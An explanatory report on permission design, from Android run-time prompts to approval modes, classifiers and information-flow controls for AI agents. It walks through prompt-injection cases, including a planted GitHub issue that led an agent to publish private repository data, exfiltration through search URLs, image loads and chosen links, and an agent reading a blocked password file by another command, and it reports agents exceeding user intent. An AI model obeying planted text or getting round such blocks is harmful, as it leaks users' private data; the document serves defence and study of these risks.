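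Google also pressured developers directly by warning them when their app requested a permission that was unusual among similar apps. According to Threatpost, Google told them that fewer than 3 per cent of similar apps used the permission, and that unnecessary requests could make their app less visible in its store. Google had been testing these warnings since late 2017. Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2019) report in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* that developers removed permissions from 59 per cent of the apps that received a warning, including both popular and obscure ones.

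This protected people without asking them anything, and a permission that an app never requests cannot become half of a dangerous pair. Some developers might have cleaned up their apps without a warning, so the 59 per cent may overstate the warning's effect. The comparison also depends on what is normal, so the store would not flag an organiser for requesting contacts, since most organisers do.

### How Android changed its questions

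Android's designers have reduced the number of questions in some versions and given people better answers to choose from in others.

| Year | Version | Change | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.0 | Prompts at first use | A better-timed question, and a real right to refuse |
| 2015 | 6.0 | Permission groups | Fewer questions, because one answer covers a group |
| 2017 | 8.0 | An app receives only the permission it asked for, but gets others in the group without a prompt when it requests them | No change in the number of questions |
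| 2019 | 10 | Location only while the app is in use | A better choice of answers |
| 2020 | 11 | One-time grants for location, camera and microphone | A better choice, but the app may ask again |
| 2020 | 11 | No further prompts after a second refusal | Fewer questions |
| 2020 | 11 | Removal of permissions from apps unused for some months | No question at all |
| 2021 | 12 | Approximate instead of exact location | A better choice of answers |
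| 2022 | 13 | Prompts for notifications, and separate permissions for pictures, video and audio | More questions, but narrower ones |
| 2023 | 14 | Access to selected photos only | A better choice of answers |
| 2026 | 17 | Prompt for access to devices on the local network | One more question |

People wanted narrower ways to grant permissions. Among Cao and colleagues' participants with Android 10, two-thirds of those who allowed location access allowed it only while the app was in use. That option addresses much of the problem Wijesekera and colleagues found in 2015, when participants said after 24 per cent of their grants that they would rather have agreed temporarily. Android 11 later introduced one-time grants.

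Permission groups reduced the number of prompts, but one answer could grant more access. Reading contacts and changing contacts belong to the same group, so a user who lets the organiser read the address book also lets it alter entries, if its developer has declared both permissions. The text-message group is more troubling because it includes both reading and sending messages, so one answer can give an app private data and a way to send it off the phone. Kirin's rules had forbidden some combinations of text-message permissions.

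Removing permissions from unused apps also limits what apps can do in combination. In December 2021, Google began extending this feature to older phones, back to Android 6.0. If someone doesn't use the organiser for several months, it loses access to contacts and can no longer fetch them for the weather app. This lowers the bound on the weather app's effective authority, even if nobody knows the two apps were connected. Any copy of the address book already in another app's files would remain.

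### A prompt about a combination

Some prompts released on phones have mentioned more than one kind of access or more than one app. Android's text message prompt asks whether an app may "send and view" messages, but it doesn't explain that an app with both kinds of access could forward a login code to a stranger. The old installation screen listed an app's contacts and internet permissions on one page and left users to work out what the app could do with both. On iPhones, the paste prompt names two apps, and the tracking prompt refers to other companies' apps in general. The other Android prompts in the table concern one app and one kind of access.

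A phone cannot reliably warn about combinations across apps because it cannot predict what the owner will install later. Suppose someone allows the organiser to read contacts in January and installs the weather app in June. There is no pair to warn about until June. The phone could then mention the organiser, but nearly every new app has internet access, so almost every installation would bring the same warning. The phone also cannot detect what the developers intend, so, like XManDroid, it would sometimes flag ordinary cooperation as collusion.

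Not knowing the future is a much weaker excuse for saying nothing about a single app. When the organiser first asks for contacts, its manifest already shows that it can use the internet, so Android could add a line saying so to the prompt without asking an extra question. The objection is that the line would appear on nearly every prompt, and people would soon stop reading it. In the 2011 laboratory study, three people volunteered that they used to look at permissions and had given up.

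A line for the rare app without internet access might be more useful, since it would stand out and people are bad at noticing which permissions an app lacks. But it could mislead them, because an app can send data out through a partner app, as Soundcomber's recorder did. The line would have to say that the app cannot use the internet "itself", and users would need to know about the other routes to understand that word.

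## How AI agents ask for approval

Phones show most permission prompts once for each app. An AI agent that asked before every action would interrupt its user all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, asked developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Companies that make agents have responded by asking users to approve more than one action at a time, or by letting a second AI model decide whether to approve.

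### What users approve

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe how the companies' coding agents ask for approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from the two companies in late May and early June 2026.

| What the user approves | Product | How it works | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call | Claude Code, Manual mode | Reads without asking, but stops before most file edits, shell commands and network access | September 2026 |
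| Each tool | Claude chatbot | The user sets a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | June 2026 |
| A folder, for one session | Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | The agent keeps its access to the folder for as long as the session exists | June 2026 |
| A list of commands | Claude Code | The user writes rules that allow, block or always ask about particular commands | September 2026 |
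| Anything inside a boundary | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The agent works in a sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside | May 2026 |
| Nothing, because a second model decides | Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review | The model judges the riskier calls | September 2026, May 2026 |
| Nothing | Claude Code's bypass mode, Codex's full access | Almost everything runs at once | September 2026, May 2026 |

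Stealing data takes two steps, reading it and sending it out. Android's run-time prompts ask about the first step, such as access to contacts, but not about internet access. Claude Code's Manual mode does the opposite, reading files without asking but asking before it uses the network. In both cases, the user is asked about only one step and has to keep the other in mind.

The sandbox in Codex limits which files and connections the agent's commands can reach. By default, commands can usually write only to the current project folder and have no network access, so a command that reads private data can't send it anywhere. A request for network access is therefore more significant than it appears, because approving it could let a command send that data out. For its own staff, OpenAI allows a list of expected websites, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according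 to *Running Codex safely*.

### Handing the question to a second model

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automatic approval on 24 March 2026 as a preview for teams. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week. In auto mode, Claude Code handles a call like this:

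1. It applies the user's own rules first, but ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It approves reads, and edits inside the project folder, apart from a few protected files.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow or block the call. The classifier first gives a quick answer, and reasons at length only if that answer is to block.
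4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for reads and searches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier does not receive tool results because they can contain hostile text from a web page, or the agent's own explanations because they could persuade it to accept a bad decision. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to some address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the posting because the user did not ask for it.

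The drawback is that the classifier cannot determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. This design works best against calls that look wrong by themselves.

Codex's Auto-review, which OpenAI had introduced by May 2026, examines only requests to leave the sandbox. A separate agent weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists actions the feature is meant to block, such as sending private data to untrusted destinations and searching for passwords. Codex still asks the user for approval before operating another app on the computer.

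### How often people approve

The available figures on approval come from the companies that sell the agents, and nobody outside has checked them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and an earlier company figure was 93 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips the prompts, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By comparison, phone owners in Cao and colleagues' study approved about 83 per cent of real prompts.

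Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe. The rate alone can't show whether people read the requests, because careful and careless reviewers will have nearly the same approval rate if nearly all requests are harmless. OpenAI reports that Auto-review, which doesn't get tired of prompts, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it examines.

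Users responded differently to plans. Claude Code can present a plan for the whole job before it changes anything, and users rejected 39 per cent of these plans. Some rejections must have been about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but people evidently read plans and use the chance to disagree. A plan also shows several steps together.

OpenAI also reports that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the sandbox, where most actions run without any approval.

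### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

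This is the strongest evidence so far that repetition makes per-call approval fail. The gap between people and the classifier is less certain, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and were probably less careful than they would be at work. A command unrelated to the job is also probably among the easiest for a classifier to block.

The classifier did less well in Anthropic's earlier test, which used real mistakes. It missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Install-time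 permissions on phones had a similar weakness.

The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and describes auto mode as a poor substitute for careful review of such changes.

### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users decide what an agent may do. They compared how users state their wishes, how each system turns those wishes into rules, and how it enforces the rules.

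Five systems predict a policy from the request or its context and give users no way to state one. Six accept policies in ordinary language, and five offer a fixed menu, often with the choices familiar from phones ("always", "once" and "never"). Three attach labels to data, such as private or public, two accept structured rules, and one accepts any program the user writes. One system belongs to two of these groups.

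The second point matters because a model may translate the user's words into the rule. If someone writes "don't share my health records", the model must decide which files and tools that covers. Four systems use a model this way, and nine enforce exactly what the user specified.

Twelve systems enforce their rules with ordinary program code or the user's own answer, so the same request gets the same result under the same rule. Others ask a model to judge each action or to write the code that checks it. A model can give different answers to the same question, and prompt injection may mislead it.

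Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little work for the user, precise rules with a formal basis, and predictable enforcement. None of the 21 systems fully has all three. They found other gaps too:

- No system comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct.
- Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.
- Six do not say what kind of attacker they defend against.
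- Only one considers that the user may want to keep data from the company that runs the agent.

The five commercial agents were better at letting users change their minds, but they tended either to ask constantly or to decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings. The agent could open Gmail through that browser without asking, although chat mode needed approval to use the same account. Many of the phone cases also had a check on one route to the data but not on another.

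Some controls did not do what their labels suggested. With the Claude chatbot's Gmail tool set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft email without asking. The browser's log showed the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic on 2 July 2026. In Claude Cowork, a warning implied that starting a new task would end the agent's permission to delete files, but the old session could still delete files if the user reopened it.

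These tests covered two companies' products for a few weeks, and the researchers could not inspect the code. Anthropic has since made automatic review the default in more of its apps, so the chatbot may now behave differently. The Gmail finding was still a defect at the time, because the user was never asked, contrary to the setting's description.

### Predicting what the user would say

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that neither of the phone's two models of consent suits agents. Install-time permissions require people to know beforehand what a program will need, but an agent discovers this during the task, partly from what its tools return. Run-time prompts suit apps that use a few resources, but a single request to an agent, such as booking a flight, may require a name, date of birth, passport and card number. Prompting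 for each would defeat the purpose of delegating the job. They propose a program that learns a user's choices and makes later ones automatically.

To see whether people's choices were predictable, the researchers asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions, five of which included data the task did not need. Each question named the request, the tool and the type of data, and offered four answers: always share, share this time, don't share this time, and never share.

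Participants overshared more often than they undershared. All but 3 per cent approved unnecessary data at least once, and nobody made the appropriate choice every time. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. They chose "always share" for 56 per cent of entertainment data and 22 per cent of financial data.

The prediction program combined a language model, which received the user's earlier answers and some personal details, with a method that looks for users who gave similar answers. Its predictions matched 85.1 per cent of the answers in the test. Its high-confidence predictions matched 94.4 per cent, but they covered only 25.9 per cent of the requests, and a person would have to decide the rest.

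Three details make the result look weaker:

- About 69 per cent of the answers in the test were "always share", so a program that always said yes would have scored 69 per cent. Without any of a user's earlier answers, the prediction program scored 66.9 per cent.
- It would have shared about 15 per cent of the items that people had said never to share.
- The test included only "always" and "never" answers. More than half of all answers had been for one occasion only, with a request to be asked again, and the test left these out.

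As in Wijesekera's phone study, the program predicted the choices of people with steady habits more accurately than those of people who weighed each case. It scored above 90 per cent for about a third of users, but 49 per cent for one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

### Keeping the older models

Other researchers want to reuse more of what phones and computers already do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with an operating system. In this comparison, the language model is an untrusted user and tools are the protected functions that programs call. The software that runs the agent is the kernel, the core of the system, which decides whether a call goes ahead.

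Pirch and colleagues tested four agents of the same type as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and accepts add-ons from other developers. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's working memory, which is like letting programs write into each other's memory. They also checked file access at the same level of privilege as the code that handled incoming text. The researchers conclude that established techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some of what these agents do remains insecure by design.

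Pirch and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues less than it first appears. They focus mainly on enforcing a rule reliably, while Wu and colleagues focus mainly on finding out what rule the user wants. Wu's group left enforcement to other work. Someone still has to specify whether the agent may send a passport number to a travel site before a kernel can enforce that rule.

The operating-system comparison even supports Wu's objection on consent at installation. An OpenClaw add-on, called a skill, consists mainly of instructions, and the model chooses which tools to call when it follows them, so the same skill can lead to different calls in different circumstances. A user who approves a skill therefore knows less about what it will do than a user who approves a phone app with a fixed list of permissions. Wu and colleagues do see a use for install-time consent where the choice is stable,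 such as connecting an agent to an email account.

Some researchers defend run-time prompts. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds approval into the software that runs the agent, which must get the user's explicit permission before a high-risk call. As with Android's dangerous permissions, someone has to decide in advance which calls are risky. Reading a file and creating a draft might both be classed as harmless.

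### What one request leaves out

Suppose someone asks an agent to read the week's messages and prepare a reply to a supplier. The agent reads the inbox, opens a web page linked in one of the messages, and then asks to create a draft. A typical approval screen would name the action and the email account, and might show the recipient and the text. The user can check whether the address looks right and the wording is polite.

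The screen would probably not refer to the web page or show that a stranger's message had supplied the address. It would also not show whether the text contained details from an unrelated message. These facts matter if the agent has read a prompt injection, because they would show the user who had influenced the draft.

The screen also doesn't show what the agent may do next. A draft seems safe because it stays in the account, but if the user has set the sending tool to "Always allow", the agent can send the draft without asking again. The user approved the two tools separately, perhaps weeks apart, and neither screen explained what the agent could do with both.

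An agent's software already keeps a list of its tool calls and their results, so the approval screen could supply some of the missing information, such as that the agent had read 14 messages and one outside web page. Showing which of these shaped the draft would be much harder, because the model takes in all the text together. A count would also appear on nearly every request, so users might soon ignore it.

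Showing the user a plan first would put reading, drafting and sending on one screen. However, the plan lists only the intended actions, and a message the agent reads later can still change the recipient.

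## AI agent tools that leak data only in combination

On a phone, a contact can leak through the weather app only if the organiser and the weather app have a channel between them. An agent's tools don't need one, because the language model reads one tool's output and then writes the next tool's input.

### How one tool's output becomes another's input

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop at the centre of such agents:

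1. The agent's software sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies with an answer for the user or a request to call a tool.
3. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The software sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the loop continues until the model gives its final answer.

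If a tool returns the address book in the third step, the model still has those contacts when it writes an email ten steps later. The address book tool and the email tool may come from different companies and contain no code for contacting each other. In the earlier model of effective authority, all of an agent's tools are linked from the start, so the bound on its authority is the union of everything they can do, and each new tool raises that bound.

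Users often assemble these sets of tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets any developer offer tools to any compatible agent, and one directory listed more than 20,000 such tools after about a year.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped to coin the term prompt injection, gave the dangerous combination a name in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three ingredients:

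- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an outsider could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

In the classic case of data theft by a phone app, the app needed only access to private data and a way to send it out, because its developer intended the theft. An AI agent can leak data even when its developer is honest and all its tools are well made, because malicious instructions can arrive in untrusted content such as a web page. The model cannot reliably tell these instructions from the user's, since both reach it as text in the same sequence.

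One tool can supply more than one part of the trifecta. An inbox contains private data, and anyone can send text to it. A tool that only fetches web pages brings in outside text and can also send data out, because the address it requests may contain the data. Loading an image can send data out in the same way. A user could therefore complete the trifecta by approving "read email" and "fetch page", without seeing a request to send anything.

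On phones, the number of app pairs made review impractical. Checking an agent takes only three yes-or-no questions, one for each ingredient of a leak, because any tool can pass data to any other, but for a useful assistant the answer to all three is often yes.

### A planted issue on GitHub

In May 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, demonstrated a complete chain in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and its official MCP server lets an agent work with a user's repositories. The researchers connected this server to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, on a test account with one public repository and several private ones.

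Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one that contained a prompt injection. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude to look at the open issues.

| Tool | What a user would approve it for | What it added to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Read issues | Dealing with bug reports | Brought the attacker's text into the conversation |
| Read repository files | Working on the owner's own projects | Brought private information into the conversation |
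| Open a pull request, a proposed change to a project | Offering changes for review | Published the private information |

The pull request was in the public repository, where anyone could read it. It revealed the names of private repositories and the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the demonstration exploited no bug in the server. The server worked through the user's account, so the agent could reach whatever the user could. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) puts the general point in terms of credentials: a valid one may open a system, but it does not establish which actions the user has authorised.

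Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each call by default, so a careful user could have stopped the theft at either the unexplained visit to a private repository or the pull request. Invariant Labs wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" instead, but gave no figure. It also reported no success rate for the attack and no real victim.

The company recommended a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Its software compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls and stops the agent if the name changes. In the demonstration, that would have blocked the agent's first read of a private repository. Like Kirin's rules, the rule targets a combination and also catches legitimate uses, such as a developer copying a fix from one project to another.

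### Closing one exit at a time

Companies have usually responded to such findings by closing the route that carried the data out. The cases collected by Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, show how many routes there are. Researchers demonstrated all of the following:

- In September 2025, the search tool in Notion, a note-taking service, accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a search could deliver data to an attacker's site.
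- In November 2025, the agent in Google's programming tool Antigravity could not open a protected file of passwords with its file tools, so it read the file with a general command instead.
- In January 2026, Claude Cowork allowed connections only to approved sites, but one of these was Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could also have an account.
- In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could load images from an outside server.

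Another case, from July 2026, resembles the covert channels on phones. Claude's tool for fetching pages could not open web addresses that the agent had composed, but it could open links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul showed that the agent's choice of links could spell out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

OpenAI has restricted outbound traffic more broadly with Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026 and limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted text can still enter the conversation and distort the answers. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of information security, said the mode was not meant for everyone because it disables some functions. Willison favours removing outbound access because an agent stays more useful without it than without either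 of the other two ingredients. He also prefers fixed rules to a model that an attacker might fool.

### Tests with ordinary tools

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted text hijacks an agent that has browser tools such as clicking, typing and opening a page. The tests used WASP, a benchmark with simulated copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion site. The agent had to post a comment or upvote a post on a page that contained the attack text. Without protection, four OpenAI models followed the attacker's instructions in 14.6 to 29.2 per cent of the GitLab cases and 36.1 to 61.1 per cent of the Reddit cases.

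Those figures count any case in which the text diverted the agent, even if the agent never completed the attacker's goal. There were only 84 cases, and the newest model tested, o4-mini, dates from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

A more recent test gave a very different result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios on coding agents as they stood in July 2026, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent if all the attempts were independent, or about 4 per cent if each scenario counts only once. Willison welcomed the result but wanted independent confirmation. He doubted that any automatic reviewer could catch a malicious software package that the agent seemed to have good reason to run.

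An agent can also leak data without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing a weekly expense report. It reads a restaurant charge in the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about non-compete clauses. No single item shows that the user may be looking for another job, but the assistant combines them and puts that conclusion in a report for the user's manager.

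The researchers built 1,000 synthetic cases of this kind. In each, the agent could choose among six tools, and it had to combine the results of two to five of them both to finish the job and to infer the secret. In a revised version of the study, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average and disclosed the secret in 88.6 per cent. A combined score, the harmonic mean of the completion rate (98.0) and the non-disclosure rate (11.4), was 20.4 out of 100:

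2 × 98.0 × 11.4 ÷ (98.0 + 11.4) ≈ 20.4

Instructions to protect privacy raised this score by only about 3.4 points. On a separate set of cases, further training raised it by 16.2 points and instructions by 5.0.

The 88.6 per cent figure comes from constructed tasks, so it is not a rate for everyday use. The researchers started with each secret, scattered clues to it among the tool results and made every one of those results necessary to the task. The agents received stored records instead of using live services. The test does show that these models usually state the conclusion once they have the clues.

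Neither kind of test measures how many real users have a dangerous set of tools. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes one risky pairing, stored user information and unrestricted web access, as common in agents that people run on their own machines, but the paper's attack relies on a tampered model.

### When one tool is malicious

Other research studies tools that are themselves malicious. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files. They produced 1,300 purely malicious tools and hid similar code inside 5,727 real ones. Existing scanners missed many of these malicious tools and also flagged harmless ones.

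Reviewing tools one at a time is the right approach when a tool itself contains harmful code, even if the scanners are poor at finding it. In the GitHub demonstration, no tool contained harmful code, so even a perfect scanner would have passed them all.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a limit for developers. Until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

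- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can use sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is wider than Willison's. It also covers an agent that damages something without sending data anywhere, for example by deleting files.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three properties. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches the model. If it runs on a test account, there is nothing private to steal. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, it cannot send the inbox to the attacker.

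An agent that needs all three properties at once should act only under supervision, such as human approval. It may also change its configuration during a session. For example, it can browse the web without access to private data, then permanently give up communication before it opens internal files.

Kirin applied a similar test when someone installed an app, but the Rule of Two applies to each session, so the same agent can do different jobs at different times. The limit works only if hostile text cannot pass from one session to the next. If an agent saves notes from a web page and reads them the next day with private files open, it is processing untrustworthy input again, and the developer has to treat the notes as untrustworthy.

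### Labels that follow the data

The Rule of Two restricts the whole agent. Information-flow control restricts particular pieces of data, so an agent may have all three ingredients as long as they don't meet in a dangerous way. FIDES, a design from Microsoft that Costa and colleagues built and tested, attaches two labels to everything the agent handles. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

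readers of the result = readers of X ∩ readers of Y

When an app received a request from another app, IPC Inspection reduced the recipient's permissions to those both apps held, but it ignored replies. FIDES applies the same idea to AI agents and also labels tool replies, because attacks on an agent usually arrive in them.

Ordinary program code checks the labels before each tool call. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted conversation. Data may go only to people on its list of readers.

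The tests of FIDES used other tasks, but the design would handle the GitHub request like this:

1. The owner asks about the open issues. The software labels this request trusted.
2. The planner, the model that chooses the tools, calls the tool that reads issues. Strangers can write issues, so the software labels their text untrusted and stores it out of sight. The planner receives only a placeholder, such as "issue 1".
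3. The planner asks a second model to summarise issue 1. This model reads the planted instructions, but it has no tools, so at worst it writes a misleading summary.
4. The software passes the summary to the owner. Nobody has opened a private repository.

Suppose instead that the planner opens the issue itself. The whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the planted text may persuade the planner to read a private repository. If the planner then asks to open the public pull request, the software refuses, both because the request comes from an untrusted conversation and because it would show everyone something that only the owner may read.

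Some tasks depend on what a message contains. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the inbox, the planner can ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question. The answer is one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction.

In CaMeL, a related 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner writes its plan as program code. According to Kolluri and colleagues, that plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent may look at hidden text and then work under tighter limits.

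### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with 36 attack goals. They ran every task against every attack in its setting. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded without protection and none succeeded with label checks, whether or not the agent also hid untrusted text from the planner.

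The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them. The last row is the simple average of the four settings.

| Setting | No protection | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

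FIDES stopped every attack but lowered task completion by about 34 percentage points. Hiding untrusted text behind placeholders recovered some of the tasks that plain checks had blocked, but it worsened results in the travel setting because GPT-4o handled the placeholders poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41 to 68 per cent.

The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. In a real office, someone has to decide which senders, files and fields to trust. The design also relies on the tools being trustworthy, and it doesn't stop an observer from learning a little from the order of the agent's tool calls. Willison adds that such research designs help people who build applications, but not users who themselves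 connect tools from different sources.

### Tasks that need all three

The rules are meant to block many of the lost tasks. In the banking setting, the user often asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. The file could come from an attacker, so reading it makes the conversation untrusted, and the software refuses the payment even if the bill is genuine. Meta concedes that some uses people want won't fit the Rule of Two, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody to approve its actions.

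Labels also spread. Once the planner directly reads one email from a stranger, everything after it is untrusted. Lists of permitted readers shrink as documents are combined. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Cem. If the summary also draws on a third document that only Ann and Dee may read, nobody may receive it. Felt and colleagues rejected taint tracking on phones partly because its labels spread to nearly everything. FIDES slows this spread by withholding text from the planner, but it cannot do so when the planner needs to read the text.

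When a rule blocks a legitimate action, the system usually asks the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues measured how often this happens on AgentDojo tasks with the model o3-mini. For each design, they counted the approvals needed across the tasks it completed and calculated the share of all tasks it completed without any approval.

| Design | Approvals | Tasks completed with none |
|---|---|---|
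| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, the researchers' own design | about 17 | 59.1% |

An agent with information-flow control asks for approval less often than one that asks before every action with consequences, but more often than one that never asks.

Prudentia gives the planner the rules so that it can choose steps that won't break them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user answers once instead of ten times. But that answer covers everything in the email, including anything the user overlooked, so it is closer to consent at installation than to a run-time prompt.

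The researchers made this comparison without human participants, assuming that a user would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. However, most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. Fewer prompts may help somewhat, because frequent interruptions can lead people to approve requests without careful thought.

Most of these rules would allow the expense report. Its sources are the user's own records, so there is no untrusted content, and the Rule of Two lets an agent act without supervision if it has only private data and a way to send it. Kolluri's rules also let a trusted conversation send data to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended it. A stricter version that always checked the list of readers would stop the report from reaching the manager, but it would also stop the restaurant charge, which comes from the same private bank statement.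 The user would then have to approve the report and notice the one sentence that doesn't belong in it.
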